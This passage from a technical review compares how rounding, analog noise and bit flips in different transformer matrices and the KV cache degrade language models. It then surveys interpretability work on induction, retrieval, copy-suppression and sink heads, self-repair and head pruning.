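Some earlier work on rounding attention matrices keeps keys at higher precision. *APTQ* (2024) describes a method that stores some of a model's matrices in 4 bits and the rest in 2. According to the survey *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025), the method gives 4 bits to the most sensitive projections, "most notably the K matrices".

APTQ does not rank matrices by rounding each one and measuring perplexity. It uses the average trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of an error function. If every parameter in a matrix gets a small independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, the function rises on average by

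$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H).$$

The average trace therefore measures the effect per parameter of errors of the same absolute size. Doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$ leaves every attention score unchanged, but it quadruples the trace for $W_K$ and divides the trace for $W_Q$ by four, while the trace for $W_V$ stays the same. A higher trace for keys than for queries or values can thus result solely from how training divided the scale between $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

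The two studies also measured different things. APTQ targets the output of the attention part, whereas Dewage and colleagues measured the final perplexity. These two measures can move in opposite directions. *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* (HosseinpourFardi, Alihadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which adjusting the rounded parameters reduced the local error by a factor of 4.6 but raised the model's perplexity 32-fold.

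They also compared a Hessian-based method with a rule that gives each type of matrix a fixed bonus or penalty in bits. On Mistral 7B, with an average of 4.5 bits per parameter, the rule reached a perplexity of 6.93, compared with 7.16 for the Hessian-based method and 6.64 for the unrounded model. Knowing a matrix's type was more useful than estimating its sensitivity, as the results of Dewage and colleagues would suggest. The comparison used one random seed and 32 short passages.

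HosseinpourFardi and colleagues point out another limit of testing matrices separately. If both $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have errors, the scores include a term containing the product of those errors. For independent errors with a mean of zero, their approximation gives the same average damage whether the errors are treated separately or jointly, but the damage varies more in the joint case. Testing one matrix at a time can therefore estimate the average damage well but understate the risk of an unusually bad result when the whole model has errors.

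### Small errors in attention and feed-forward matrices

In *Attention Under Attack*, Rahman and Qian (2026) compared how analog noise affects attention and the feed-forward part. They simulated five older language models (BERT, DistilBERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa) on a chip that stores parameters as electrical conductances. The random error in each stored parameter had a standard deviation of 5% of the maximum conductance. The simulation also added noise when the chip read a parameter or produced an output, and let the conductances drift over time.

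With noise in every matrix, accuracy fell by one to three percentage points on sentiment classification and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The drop was larger on answering questions about a passage, where RoBERTa's F1 score (the overlap between its answers and the correct ones) fell from 95 to 89. Rahman and Qian attribute the larger drop to the need to find the exact words of the answer, which takes precise attention.

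They then applied noise to the matrices of one component at a time. Noise in the query, key and value projections caused the largest losses, followed by noise in the output projection. The feed-forward matrices were more robust. Matrix size cannot explain this result, because each feed-forward matrix in BERT has four times as many parameters as $W_Q$.

The differences behind this ranking are small compared with the variation between runs. BERT's score on the sentence-pair task fell by one point with noise everywhere, and the standard deviation over three runs was 0.5 points. Noise in a single component may change the score by even less. Accuracy also doesn't reflect all of the damage. DeBERTa's accuracy on the same task fell by only two points, but its loss rose from 0.48 to 1.40.

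The noise may also be smaller in some matrices than in others. It is proportional to the largest value, so a few very large parameters increase the error in all the others that share their scale. In a column of 768 normally distributed parameters, the noise would be about 17% of the typical parameter size. If the largest parameter were ten times the typical size, the noise would be 50%.

Rahman and Qian conclude that noise mainly disrupts where the model attends rather than how it transforms the information there. The sensitivity of values fits this explanation poorly, because value errors cannot change attention weights in their own layer. Rahman and Qian also tested two newer models, Phi-3-mini and Llama 3.2 1B, on science questions. Both lost 2.6 points at the same noise level and 6 to 7 points at twice that level. Because they added noise to the whole model in these tests, the results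 do not show whether the ranking of components holds for newer models.

Rounding experiments on GPT-2 by HosseinpourFardi and colleagues point in the same direction after adjusting for the number of parameters. Rounding only the query, key and value matrices to 3 bits gave a perplexity of 38.35, and rounding only the feed-forward matrices gave 53.71. The feed-forward matrices had the larger total effect, but they hold 67% of the parameters outside the embeddings, against 25% for the three projections. If both tests started from the unrounded perplexity of 24.36, rounding the projections raised the loss about 1.5 times as much per rounded parameter. This difference is much smaller than the one between $W_V$ and $W_Q$ in Llama 3 8B.

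The same experiments also show that in GPT-2 the first feed-forward matrix, which expands the vector, is more sensitive to rounding than the second, which shrinks it again. A search that measured how each choice of bit width affected the model's output gave the first matrix two more bits than the second.

### Large errors in calculated results

Flipping bits in calculated results gives the opposite ranking of the feed-forward matrices. Huang and colleagues flipped single bits in the results of each component in the last layer while the model produced the first token of its answer. Errors from the matrices that expand the vector did the least harm, errors in the query, key and value results did moderate harm, and errors from the down-projection, which shrinks the vector, did the most. The table shows accuracy on yes/no questions, in percent.

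| Model | No fault | Fault in down-projection result | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 84.00 | 76.78 | 7.22 |
| DeepSeek-LLM 7B | 82.13 | 72.13 | 10.00 |
| Gemma 7B | 85.01 | 74.58 | 10.43 |

These losses are too large if bits were flipped uniformly at random and only flips of the top exponent bit do harm. One flip in 16 would hit that bit, so Phi could lose at most 5.25 points even if every such flip made the answer wrong. Either other bits also matter this close to the output, or the experiment flipped high bits more often. The figures are therefore useful for ranking components but not for estimating how often a random fault causes a wrong answer.

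Huang and colleagues explain the ranking by the change in width, arguing that expansion spreads an error over more numbers and shrinking concentrates it. But their software flips a bit after the multiplication has finished, so the matrix being ranked can no longer spread or concentrate the error. A simpler explanation is where the error goes next. A wrong number from the down-projection goes straight into the residual stream, while a wrong query first passes through the softmax and a wrong value is multiplied by an attention weight of at most 1.

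The choice of stage also limited the damage that faults in the three projections could do. A fault at the first-token stage could corrupt only one token's query, key or value, whereas a wrong parameter in $W_K$ or $W_V$ affects many tokens. The ranking is therefore consistent with $W_V$ being sensitive to rounding.

In *ReaLM*, Xie and colleagues found a similar ranking during prefill and decoding. Errors in the results of the output projection and the last feed-forward matrix did far more harm than errors elsewhere. The errors they compared were enormous. The bit they flipped changes a 32-bit integer by at least 500 million, whereas the sum of 4,096 products of 8-bit numbers is at most 66 million. Their number format probably capped these errors in keys and values but not in the output projection, as explained in the discussion of value faults.

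They also simulated running a chip below its normal 0.9 volts, which saves energy but causes more errors in the high bits. For each component, they looked for the voltage that minimized total energy use, including the energy needed to repeat calculations with harmful errors. The lower this voltage, the more errors the component tolerates.

| Component | OPT-1.3B (volts) | Llama 3 8B (volts) |
|---|---|---|
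| Queries | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Keys | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Values | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Attention scores | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Weighted average of values | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Output projection | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| First feed-forward matrices | 0.75 | 0.77 and 0.78 |
| Last feed-forward matrix | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The value projection tolerates the most errors of the three in both models, the opposite of the usual result when parameters are rounded. Its margin over the other two is clear in OPT-1.3B but only 0.01 to 0.02 volts in Llama 3 8B. Attention scores and averaged values rank in the opposite order for error tolerance in the two models. Xie and colleagues measured perplexity for OPT and multiple-choice accuracy for Llama, so the different results could come from either the model or the measure.

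Xie and colleagues also varied the number and size of the errors while keeping their sum constant. Resilient components such as keys tolerated a few large errors or many small ones, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors severely damaged the model. The output projection and the last feed-forward matrix tolerated only many small errors. Components therefore differ most in how well they tolerate rare, large errors, which most resemble exponent flips.

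**Errors during GPU instructions.** Chai and colleagues compared attention with other parts of six small models, without separating queries, keys and values. The model's final output was wrong about as often after an error in the feed-forward output as after one in the attention output, in roughly 3% to 6% of cases. The final matrix, which produces the token scores and has no later layer to correct its errors, was the most vulnerable part in every model. Errors there made the final output wrong in more than 18% of cases in Qwen3-0.6B.

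Normalisation had the lowest rate, generally below 2%. A wrong number in the normalised vector affects only the attention or feed-forward part that uses it. This is compatible with the finding in *ReaLM* that normalisation makes errors worse, because that finding concerns wrong numbers in the residual stream, which distort every later normalisation.

### Keys and values in a compressed cache

A third group of experiments leaves the parameters intact and stores the keys and values in the KV cache with fewer bits. In most of these experiments, keys are more sensitive than values. *MiSTiQ* (2026) reports that giving keys more bits than values can improve accuracy for the same total number of bits, and *D-Quant* (2026) also allocates more memory to keys.

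*Quantize What Counts* (2025) argues that keys are more sensitive than values because they are larger. In models with up to 70 billion parameters, key matrices had much larger norms than value matrices, so rounding both to the same number of bits produces larger errors in the keys. These larger errors don't necessarily matter more, though, because a model with large keys can have correspondingly small queries, which reduce the effect of key errors on the attention scores.

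Gupta and Li (2026), in *Memory-Efficient Speculative Decoding with Quantized Draft KV Cache*, tested whether keys need more precision because of the keys themselves or because of how they are rounded. They first added Gaussian noise to cached vectors in Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a standard deviation of 3% of the layer's root-mean-square value. The model's most probable next token stayed the same in 99.2% of cases when the noise was in the values, but in only 61.7% when it was in the keys.

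A few very large key coordinates could produce this gap. Suppose 126 of a key's 128 coordinates have a size of 1 and two have a size of 100. The root-mean-square value is then 12.5, and noise at 3% of that is 0.38, more than a third of a typical coordinate. Without the large coordinates, the noise would be 0.03. Gupta and Li did not measure the large coordinates directly, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

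The main experiment used speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and a larger model accepts or rejects them. Only the draft model's cache was compressed, so the share of accepted tokens shows how much the compression hurt. With one scale per token, 8-bit keys and 4-bit values gave an acceptance rate 10.87 percentage points higher than 4-bit keys and 8-bit values. With a separate scale for each key coordinate in every group of 32 tokens, 8-bit keys and 4-bit values gave a rate 0.25 points lower than the reverse.

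A small example shows why the scale matters so much. Suppose a key has one coordinate of 70 and another of 0.7.

| How the software rounds the key | Step size for the small coordinate | 0.7 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits, one scale for the whole key | 10 | 0 |
| 8 bits, one scale for the whole key | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 4 bits, own scale for a coordinate that ranges from −1 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.73 |

With one scale for the whole key, the large coordinate makes the scale too coarse to represent the small one at 4 bits, and 8 bits preserve it only roughly. Giving each coordinate its own scale solves the problem and takes no extra storage except for the scales themselves.

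The six model pairs in the main experiment also differed in how the software rounded values, so Gupta and Li ran a stricter test on one Qwen2.5 pair in which they changed only the rounding of keys. The advantage of giving keys more bits fell from 28.70 points to −0.33. At lower precision, with 4 bits for one and 2 bits for the other, it fell from 15.05 points to −3.66. Keys still needed more precision in one task, finding a password in a text of about 16,000 tokens. In that task, 4-bit keys with 2-bit values beat the reverse by 81 points with the old key rounding and by 16 points with the new rounding.

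Which row a fault hits probably matters more in $W_K$ than in $W_V$. Each key or value coordinate comes from one row of its projection matrix, and *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* (2026) reports much less variation between value coordinates than between key coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Why cached keys and key parameters rank differently

Two of these studies tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and got opposite results. In one, rounding the value projections did twice as much damage as rounding the key projections. In the other, noise in cached keys did far more damage than noise in cached values. The difference must come from the kind of error or from how the damage was measured.

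When software rounds a cache, the errors in different tokens are largely independent, so if a head attends equally to 100 tokens, averaging makes the value errors about ten times smaller. But a wrong parameter in $W_V$ causes similar errors in all the tokens if the feature it multiplies is similar in all of them, and averaging does not shrink those errors.

Unlike values, keys are more sensitive to independent errors than to a change they all share. A wrong parameter in $W_K$ can change all the keys equally, and the softmax fully or partly cancels such a change, but it does not cancel independent errors in cached keys. Compressing the cache therefore does relatively more harm through the keys, and less through the values, than corrupting the parameters does.

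Long queries and independent errors explain the sensitivity of keys better than the exponential in the softmax alone, which is the explanation *D-Quant* gives. The exponential can greatly increase one token's share, but for small errors the softmax as a whole at least halves the change, as noted earlier.

The learnt bias that Qwen2.5 adds to every key is another likely cause. Rounding $W_K$ doesn't change the bias, but noise added to the finished key scales with the whole vector, including any large coordinates that come from the bias.

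### The most sensitive part for each fault

None of these experiments compared the effects of flipping the same number of top exponent bits in the stored $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$, output and feed-forward matrices, so we have to rely on the formulas for that comparison. A huge error in $W_Q$ or $W_K$ can only redistribute attention among the existing values. A huge error in $W_V$, $W_O$ or a feed-forward matrix can make the residual stream wrong by any amount, unless the design normalises the values or the number format caps the error. We cannot rank these three in general from the formulas.

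A faulty weight's position within its matrix can matter more than which matrix it is in. For example, *Rotated Robustness* traced collapses of OPT-125M to a single large input feature. A fault in a $W_Q$ weight that multiplies such a feature may do more harm than a fault of the same size in a $W_V$ weight that does not.

The number of failures a matrix causes also depends on its size, so the most sensitive matrix may not cause the most failures. In Llama 3.1 8B, the feed-forward part holds 81% of each layer's parameters and $W_V$ holds 1.9%. A random memory fault is 14 times as likely to hit the feed-forward down-projection as $W_V$. The down-projection will therefore cause more failures in total unless a fault in $W_V$ is at least 14 times as likely to cause a failure as one in the down-projection.

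| Fault | Most sensitive part | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding a whole attention matrix to 3 bits | $W_V$ in most models, $W_K$ or $W_O$ in some | Measured in nine models |
| The same rounding, per parameter, in Llama 3 8B | $W_V$, about 12 times $W_Q$ | Calculated from measured shares and matrix sizes |
| Analog noise in one component | Query, key and value projections as a group | Measured in simulations of older, smaller models |
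| Large error in a calculated result | Output projection and last feed-forward matrix, among the matrices within a layer | Measured, mostly with 8-bit inputs or in the last layer |
| Rounding cached vectors with one scale per token | Keys | Measured in six model pairs |
| Rounding cached vectors with a scale per key coordinate | Neither at 4 and 8 bits; keys at 2 and 4 bits when the model must find a password | Measured in six model pairs; password task in one model |
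| Top exponent bit of one float16 parameter | $W_V$, $W_O$ or feed-forward matrices, rather than $W_Q$ or $W_K$ | Inferred from the formulas |
| Moderate error in one parameter | Parameters that multiply an unusually large input feature, in any matrix | Inferred from the formulas and from traced failures in OPT-125M |
| Random memory faults across a whole layer | Feed-forward matrices, by total number of failures | Inferred from matrix sizes, assuming similar harm per parameter |

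## Which attention heads matter and what they do

The rankings of matrices average over all the heads in a layer, but heads do different work, so two faults of the same size in the same kind of matrix can differ greatly in effect. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 query heads, carried out tasks with records of earlier attempts in its prompt. Masking the five heads that scored highest for copying from long texts removed much of the benefit of these records, while masking five random heads had little effect.

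A fault in a random parameter of $W_Q$ has about a 1 in 200 chance of affecting one of those five heads. In $W_K$ or $W_V$ the chance is up to 1 in 51, because the model's query heads share only 256 pairs of key and value heads. A single fault in a key weight can therefore disturb several heads with unrelated functions.

### Measuring a head's importance

Researchers usually measure a head's importance by ablation. They replace its output and see how much worse the model does. Three replacements are common:

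- Zero ablation sets the output to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the head's average output over many texts.
- Resample ablation uses the head's output on another text, picked at random.

The choice of ablation method matters when part of a head's output is constant. Suppose one coordinate of the output is 5 in half of all texts and 7 in the other half. Mean ablation sets it to 6, which removes the information about the text but keeps the constant part that later layers rely on. Zero ablation removes both, so it can overstate the importance of the information. Resample ablation inserts 5 or 7, which avoids using 6, a value that never occurs in a real run.

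A drop in the model's score after removing heads means little without a control. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes a control that removes the same number of heads from each layer, drawn at random from outside the group under study, with three random seeds. The importance of the group is the average score after the random removals minus the score after removing the group. The test examples differ from those used to select the heads.

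Activation patching replaces an internal value from one run with the corresponding value from another. Suppose a text reads "The safe has a red key and the door has a blue key", and the model must complete either "The safe opens with the key that is" or "The door opens with the key that is". An experimenter runs both prompts, then reruns the safe prompt, replacing one head's output at the last token with that head's output from the door prompt. If the answer changes from "red" to "blue", that head carries information the model uses to choose between the colours.

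Patching the head's query, keys and values separately shows how the head does this. If it uses its query to find the right colour, replacing only the last token's query with the one from the door prompt should change the answer to "blue". Patching the opening sentence's keys and values from the door prompt does nothing, because the causal mask makes them identical in both runs. Testing the values requires a second text with the colours swapped. With the values from that text, the head should still attend to the token for the colour of the safe's key, but copy "blue" from it.

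These patches resemble query, key and value faults, except that a patch inserts a vector the model could have produced itself, while a fault can insert one that never occurs in normal use.

### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has appeared before. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", the head raises the probability of "Lovelace". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that such heads play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt.

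The mechanism needs two heads in different layers, as the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) explains. If each word is one token, it works like this:

1. A head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and copies information about it. The vector for "Lovelace" now also encodes that "Ada" came before it.
2. At the second "Ada", the induction head's query matches keys that encode "preceded by Ada", so the head attends to "Lovelace".
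3. The head's value and output projections raise the score of "Lovelace" as the next token.

Removing induction heads can destroy a model's ability to learn patterns from the prompt. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which models had to learn artificial token sequences from the prompt. When the output of every induction head was set to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did far worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had a small or negligible effect.

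The experiment removed heads and did not corrupt them, so the effects of faults are predictions from the formulas:

- A query fault makes the induction head look for the wrong token, so it copies an unrelated word.
- A key fault can hide the right token or make a wrong one match.
- A value fault leaves the search intact. The head finds "Lovelace" but also adds an error that points along the same line whatever word it copies.
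- A value fault in the earlier head damages the information about the previous token. The induction head builds its keys from this information, so a value fault in one layer acts as a key fault in another.

The direction in which a fault moves the parameters probably matters too. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that only three dimensions of parameter space accounted for the emergence of an induction head in a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task. A small fault that hardly moves the parameters along those dimensions may leave the induction head almost intact, though a large one can still disrupt it by adding noise.

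### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads copy facts from anywhere in a long text. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), which introduced the term, identifies them with a needle-in-a-haystack test. The experimenter hides a short statement (the needle) among irrelevant passages and asks the model about it. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes the scoring rule. A head gets credit for a needle token if the model outputs that token while the head attends to it more than to any other token. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle it copies this way, averaged over many tests.

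Few heads score highly. In the two versions of Qwen3-30B that *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) examines, almost all the strong retrieval heads are in the second half of the layers, and the scores hardly change from one document to another. Models made by further training a base model also keep its retrieval heads, according to the 2024 paper, so a list made for the base model should remain useful. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026), however, identifies the active heads separately for each context and question.

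*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) reports one of the strongest effects of removing retrieval heads. It ranks heads by how much their output raises the score of the correct answer token, not just by where they attend. The models answered 800 questions from NoLiMa, a long-text benchmark whose questions avoid the wording of the relevant passage. Mean ablation of the 50 top-ranked heads reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones to nearly zero in most of the six models tested, which were from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.1 families.

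This test could be circular, because removing heads that raise an answer's score must lower that score whether or not the heads retrieve anything. So the researchers also removed the lowest-ranked heads, whose effect on the score was equally large in absolute terms. Performance stayed close to normal, as it did when they removed random heads. Their ranking identified important heads better than attention alone in three models, about as well in two, and worse in one when they removed many heads.

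Retrieval heads also matter for multi-step reasoning. According to *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), masking the 50 most influential retrieval heads in the 2024 experiments cut performance on such tasks by up to 50%.

A query fault in a retrieval head should make the model copy from the wrong passage, or miss the fact and guess. A key fault could make one passage of a document hard to find for every question about that document until the software rebuilds the cache. With a value fault, the head should find the right passage but copy it badly. All three effects are predictions. Tests with short prompts could also miss a fault in one of these heads, because short prompts give the head little to retrieve.

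### Copy-suppression heads

Some heads lower the probability of words that have already appeared. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one of them in detail, L10H7 in GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely.

The researchers first checked this mechanism in the head's weights. They used $W_Q^\top W_K$ to score a vector representing a predicted token against the keys for every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the token's own key scored highest. They then calculated how the head's output changes token scores when it attends to a given token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose scores fell most.

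Deleting everything the head does except this mechanism preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text, measured by KL divergence. Restricting only where the head reads from preserved 95.2%, and restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1%, so the description of what it writes is the less complete of the two.

A fault that silences this head should make GPT-2 Small repeat words more often. The ablation results support this. Researchers sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, taking only cases where removing it made the model worse, and 80% of these were copy suppression. The effects of corrupting the head are still predictions. A query fault should make it suppress the wrong word, which could be the correct answer. A key fault could stop it from attending to a repeated word or make it suppress one word throughout a text. With a value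 fault, the head should still attend to "love" but change the scores of unrelated words.

### A circuit for choosing a name

A circuit is a group of components that perform a task together. One of the best-known circuits in GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "John and Mary met at the station, and Mary handed a ticket to". The correct answer is "John", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues described the circuit in 2023, and it works roughly as follows:

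1. Early heads detect that "Mary" occurs twice.
2. Heads in the middle layers pass this information to the last token, where it changes the queries of three later heads, called name movers, so that they attend less to "Mary".
3. The name movers attend to "John" and copy it to the output.
4. Two negative heads, one of which is L10H7, attend to "John" because the model now predicts it, and lower its score slightly.

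The usual measure of success is the score of "John" minus the score of "Mary". If this difference is positive, the model prefers "John".

The circuit shows why the same kind of fault can have different effects in different heads. A value fault in an early head can hide the repetition of "Mary". The name movers then compute the wrong query, although their own parameters are correct. A query fault in a name mover could have the same result. A value fault in a name mover would leave it attending to "John" but distort what it copies.

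### Self-repair

If the name movers stop working, other heads partly replace them. McDougall and colleagues measured this effect, called self-repair, by removing all three name movers and recording how the contribution of every later head changed.

The two negative heads had less of a prediction to suppress, so they lowered the score of "John" less. This accounted for 39% of the repair. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which attend more to a name when the name movers don't copy it. With the name movers gone, the backup heads copied "John" instead.

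The numbers below illustrate the effect on the score difference. They are invented, but the negative heads' share of the repair is close to the measured 39%. The last column assumes a query fault that makes the name movers copy "Mary" and leaves the backup heads inactive.

| Contribution to "John" minus "Mary" | Intact | Name movers removed | Name movers copy "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | +3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
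| Negative heads | −1.0 | −0.2 | +1.0 |
| Backup heads | 0 | +1.2 | 0 |
| Rest of the model | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Total | +3.0 | +2.0 | −1.0 |

Removing the name movers takes away a contribution of 3 but lowers the total by only 1, so an experimenter who looked only at the total would think they contribute a third as much as they do. In the last column, the negative heads help by suppressing "Mary", but the model still gives the wrong answer. In this example, corrupting the heads does four times as much damage as removing them.

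One way to avoid underestimating a head's effect is to remove its backup heads at the same time. Another is to ablate only the direct path from the head to the output, keeping the outputs of later heads unchanged. McDougall and colleagues used this second method on L10H7 and found that most of the head's effect on the loss came through the direct path. When they removed L10H7 completely, the other negative head often compensated for it.

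They also tested what activates the backup heads by editing only these heads' queries. Removing changes in the residual stream direction that represents the word "John" made little difference to most backup heads, so those heads must respond to something else in the name movers' output. This makes it hard to predict which faults would activate them. A fault that removes all of a name mover's output probably would, but a fault that leaves part of its usual output intact might not.

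Because of self-repair, an effect visible in the middle of a model can disappear by its output. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studies heads that help two small models, with 14 and 410 million parameters, distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. Removing these heads did more harm than removing control heads. In the larger model, the difference was clearest in the first 12 layers and had disappeared by the final layers at nearly every training stage tested. The paper attributes this to heads with overlapping functions, which would protect a model even if no later head changed its behaviour.

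### Attention sinks

Many heads give most of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Such a token is called an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues counted the heads whose average attention weight on the first token was at least 0.8. These made up 46% of heads in the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, 73% in the one with 70 billion and 78% in the one with 405 billion. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that punctuation, line breaks and words such as "the" can also become sinks.

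Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing. But it can add almost nothing to the residual stream by putting nearly all its weight on a sink, a token whose value vector is very short. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that normally attends to the first token but switches sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. The apostrophe's value vector is much longer, so the head adds much to the residual stream only when it attends there.

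The first token's key vector is also short. It attracts attention because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries, according to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024). A fault in the query weights that turns the queries away from this direction should therefore move attention to ordinary tokens, and the head would copy from them when it should add nothing.

Sinks may also slow the spread of errors between tokens. Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through the layers. The effect spread more when they removed the special token that normally starts every text. A wrong vector at one token should likewise spread less when there is a sink. But the experiment changed only one word of the input, while a wrong parameter can affect every token, including the sink.

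Losing the attention sink can make a model's predictions much worse. In a model with 120 million parameters, trained with the same special token at the start of every context, leaving that token out raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, or perplexity from about 15 to 1,900. When the training data did not always put a special token first, leaving it out made almost no difference, because whichever token came first became the sink.

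### Very large activations

In many models, the sink tokens' residual vectors also have a few entries, called massive activations, that can exceed ordinary entries by several orders of magnitude. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that the feed-forward part of layer 7 creates these activations in Qwen3 8B, and those of the last two layers, 35 and 36, cancel them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations appear abruptly within one layer.

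The first token develops massive activations because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weight is always 1, so each early attention layer multiplies its normalised vector by a fixed matrix, the sum of $W_O W_V$ over all heads. This steers almost any token towards the direction that the feed-forward part amplifies. When Sun and colleagues put each token of Qwen3 8B's vocabulary in first place, 99.93% of them developed massive activations.

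We can predict from this that a finite fault in $W_Q$ or $W_K$ in an early layer can't stop the massive activations from forming at the first token, because it can't change that token's output. A fault in $W_V$ or $W_O$ could change the output and stop them. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger to a single entry of the vector that enters the feed-forward part. The massive activations appear once this entry is large enough, or small enough in some models. A value fault that pushed the entry across the threshold could remove the sink or create another one at an ordinary token.

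Normalisation turns massive activations into a nearly constant vector. If two of 4,096 entries dominate and are equally large, each becomes about 45 after normalisation, while the others shrink to almost nothing. The sink's key then depends on just two columns of $W_K$, and its value on the same two columns of $W_V$. Faults in these columns should do far more damage than faults elsewhere in the same matrix.

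Sinks and massive activations usually occur together, but neither requires the other. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different designs and measured the largest activation and the share of heads with a sink.

| Design | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each part of a layer | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
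| Learnt gate on each head, controlled by the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Standard, trained only on predictions after at least 1,024 tokens | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The gate lets the model reduce a head's output directly, so the model has little need for an attention sink. Faults in the two critical columns should therefore matter less in a gated model, but the gate adds parameters that can also be faulty.

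### How many heads a model can lose

In 2019, two teams removed attention heads from translation models with only minor losses in performance, according to *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Voita and colleagues chose which heads to remove by training a gate for each one, and Michel and colleagues by calculating an importance score.

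Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested 14 newer models with up to 14 billion parameters. They compared 12 ways of identifying inactive heads and zeroed the heads each one selected. The table gives the largest percentage of heads they could zero while accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, stayed within 1% of normal.

| Model | Selected by attention to the first token | Selected by the best other measure |
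|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.56 | 17.11 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.42 | 8.34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.25 | 7.54 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.04 | 9.88 |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.61 | 12.18 |

The best measure in most models was the average length of a head's output compared with the other heads in its layer. Attention to the first token is a weaker measure because it leaves out the values. A head can attend mostly to the first token and still produce useful output from the other tokens.

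The researchers selected the heads again for each input, so these figures don't show that a model has 12% of heads it never needs. They also cite work on Llama 2 7B in which the effect of removing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. A fault in such a head could look harmless in a test on encyclopedia articles and still damage how the model handles code.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed heads permanently and had more success using attention to the first token to choose them. In Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, removing any single head with a strong sink (heavy attention to the first token) barely changed MMLU accuracy, while removing one with a weak sink sometimes lowered it. When they removed the heads with the strongest sinks together, at a pruning ratio of 12.5%, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice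 tasks fell from 64.8% to 64.1% in Gemma 3 4B. At 25%, it fell from 67.3% to 63.1% in Llama 3.1 8B, but perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Sok and colleagues did not test the OLMo 2 models, where first-token attention worked worst, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues allowed a smaller loss of accuracy. Removing the first token is disastrous, but this is compatible with the results because it disturbs every head with a sink at once and changes what those heads write, whereas pruning makes the selected heads write nothing.

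### Removing a head and corrupting it

Sok and colleagues remove a head by setting its block of $W_O$ to zero, so it adds nothing to the residual stream, whatever its queries, keys and values are. A corrupted head still writes to the residual stream. Faults in the query or key weights make it write a wrong mixture of values, and faults in the value weights can add an error of any size. The harm from removing a head is therefore a poor estimate of the harm from corrupting it, probably most clearly for heads with an attention sink.

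In this example, a head of width 128 gives the first token an attention weight of 0.9. A bit flip raises one parameter from 0.02 to 0.32, as in earlier examples. The parameter multiplies a feature that is nonzero only at the first token, where its value is either 1 or, because of massive activations, 45. The query coordinate is 1.

| Effect of the flip | Feature of 1 | Feature of 45 |
|---|---|---|
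| In $W_K$: change in the first token's score | 0.027 | 1.2 |
| In $W_K$: first token's new attention weight | 0.902 | 0.968 |
| The same, if the query coordinate is −1 | 0.898 | 0.731 |
| In $W_V$: change in one coordinate of the head's output | 0.27 | 12.2 |

The worst key fault raises the total weight on the other tokens from 0.1 to 0.27, so the head copies almost three times as much from them as it should. The value fault is more serious. The head should write almost nothing, and removing it might do no harm, but with the fault it adds nearly the same wrong vector at every later token that attends to the sink. If the entries of $W_O$ have a typical size of 0.02, each entry of the residual vector changes by about 0.24.

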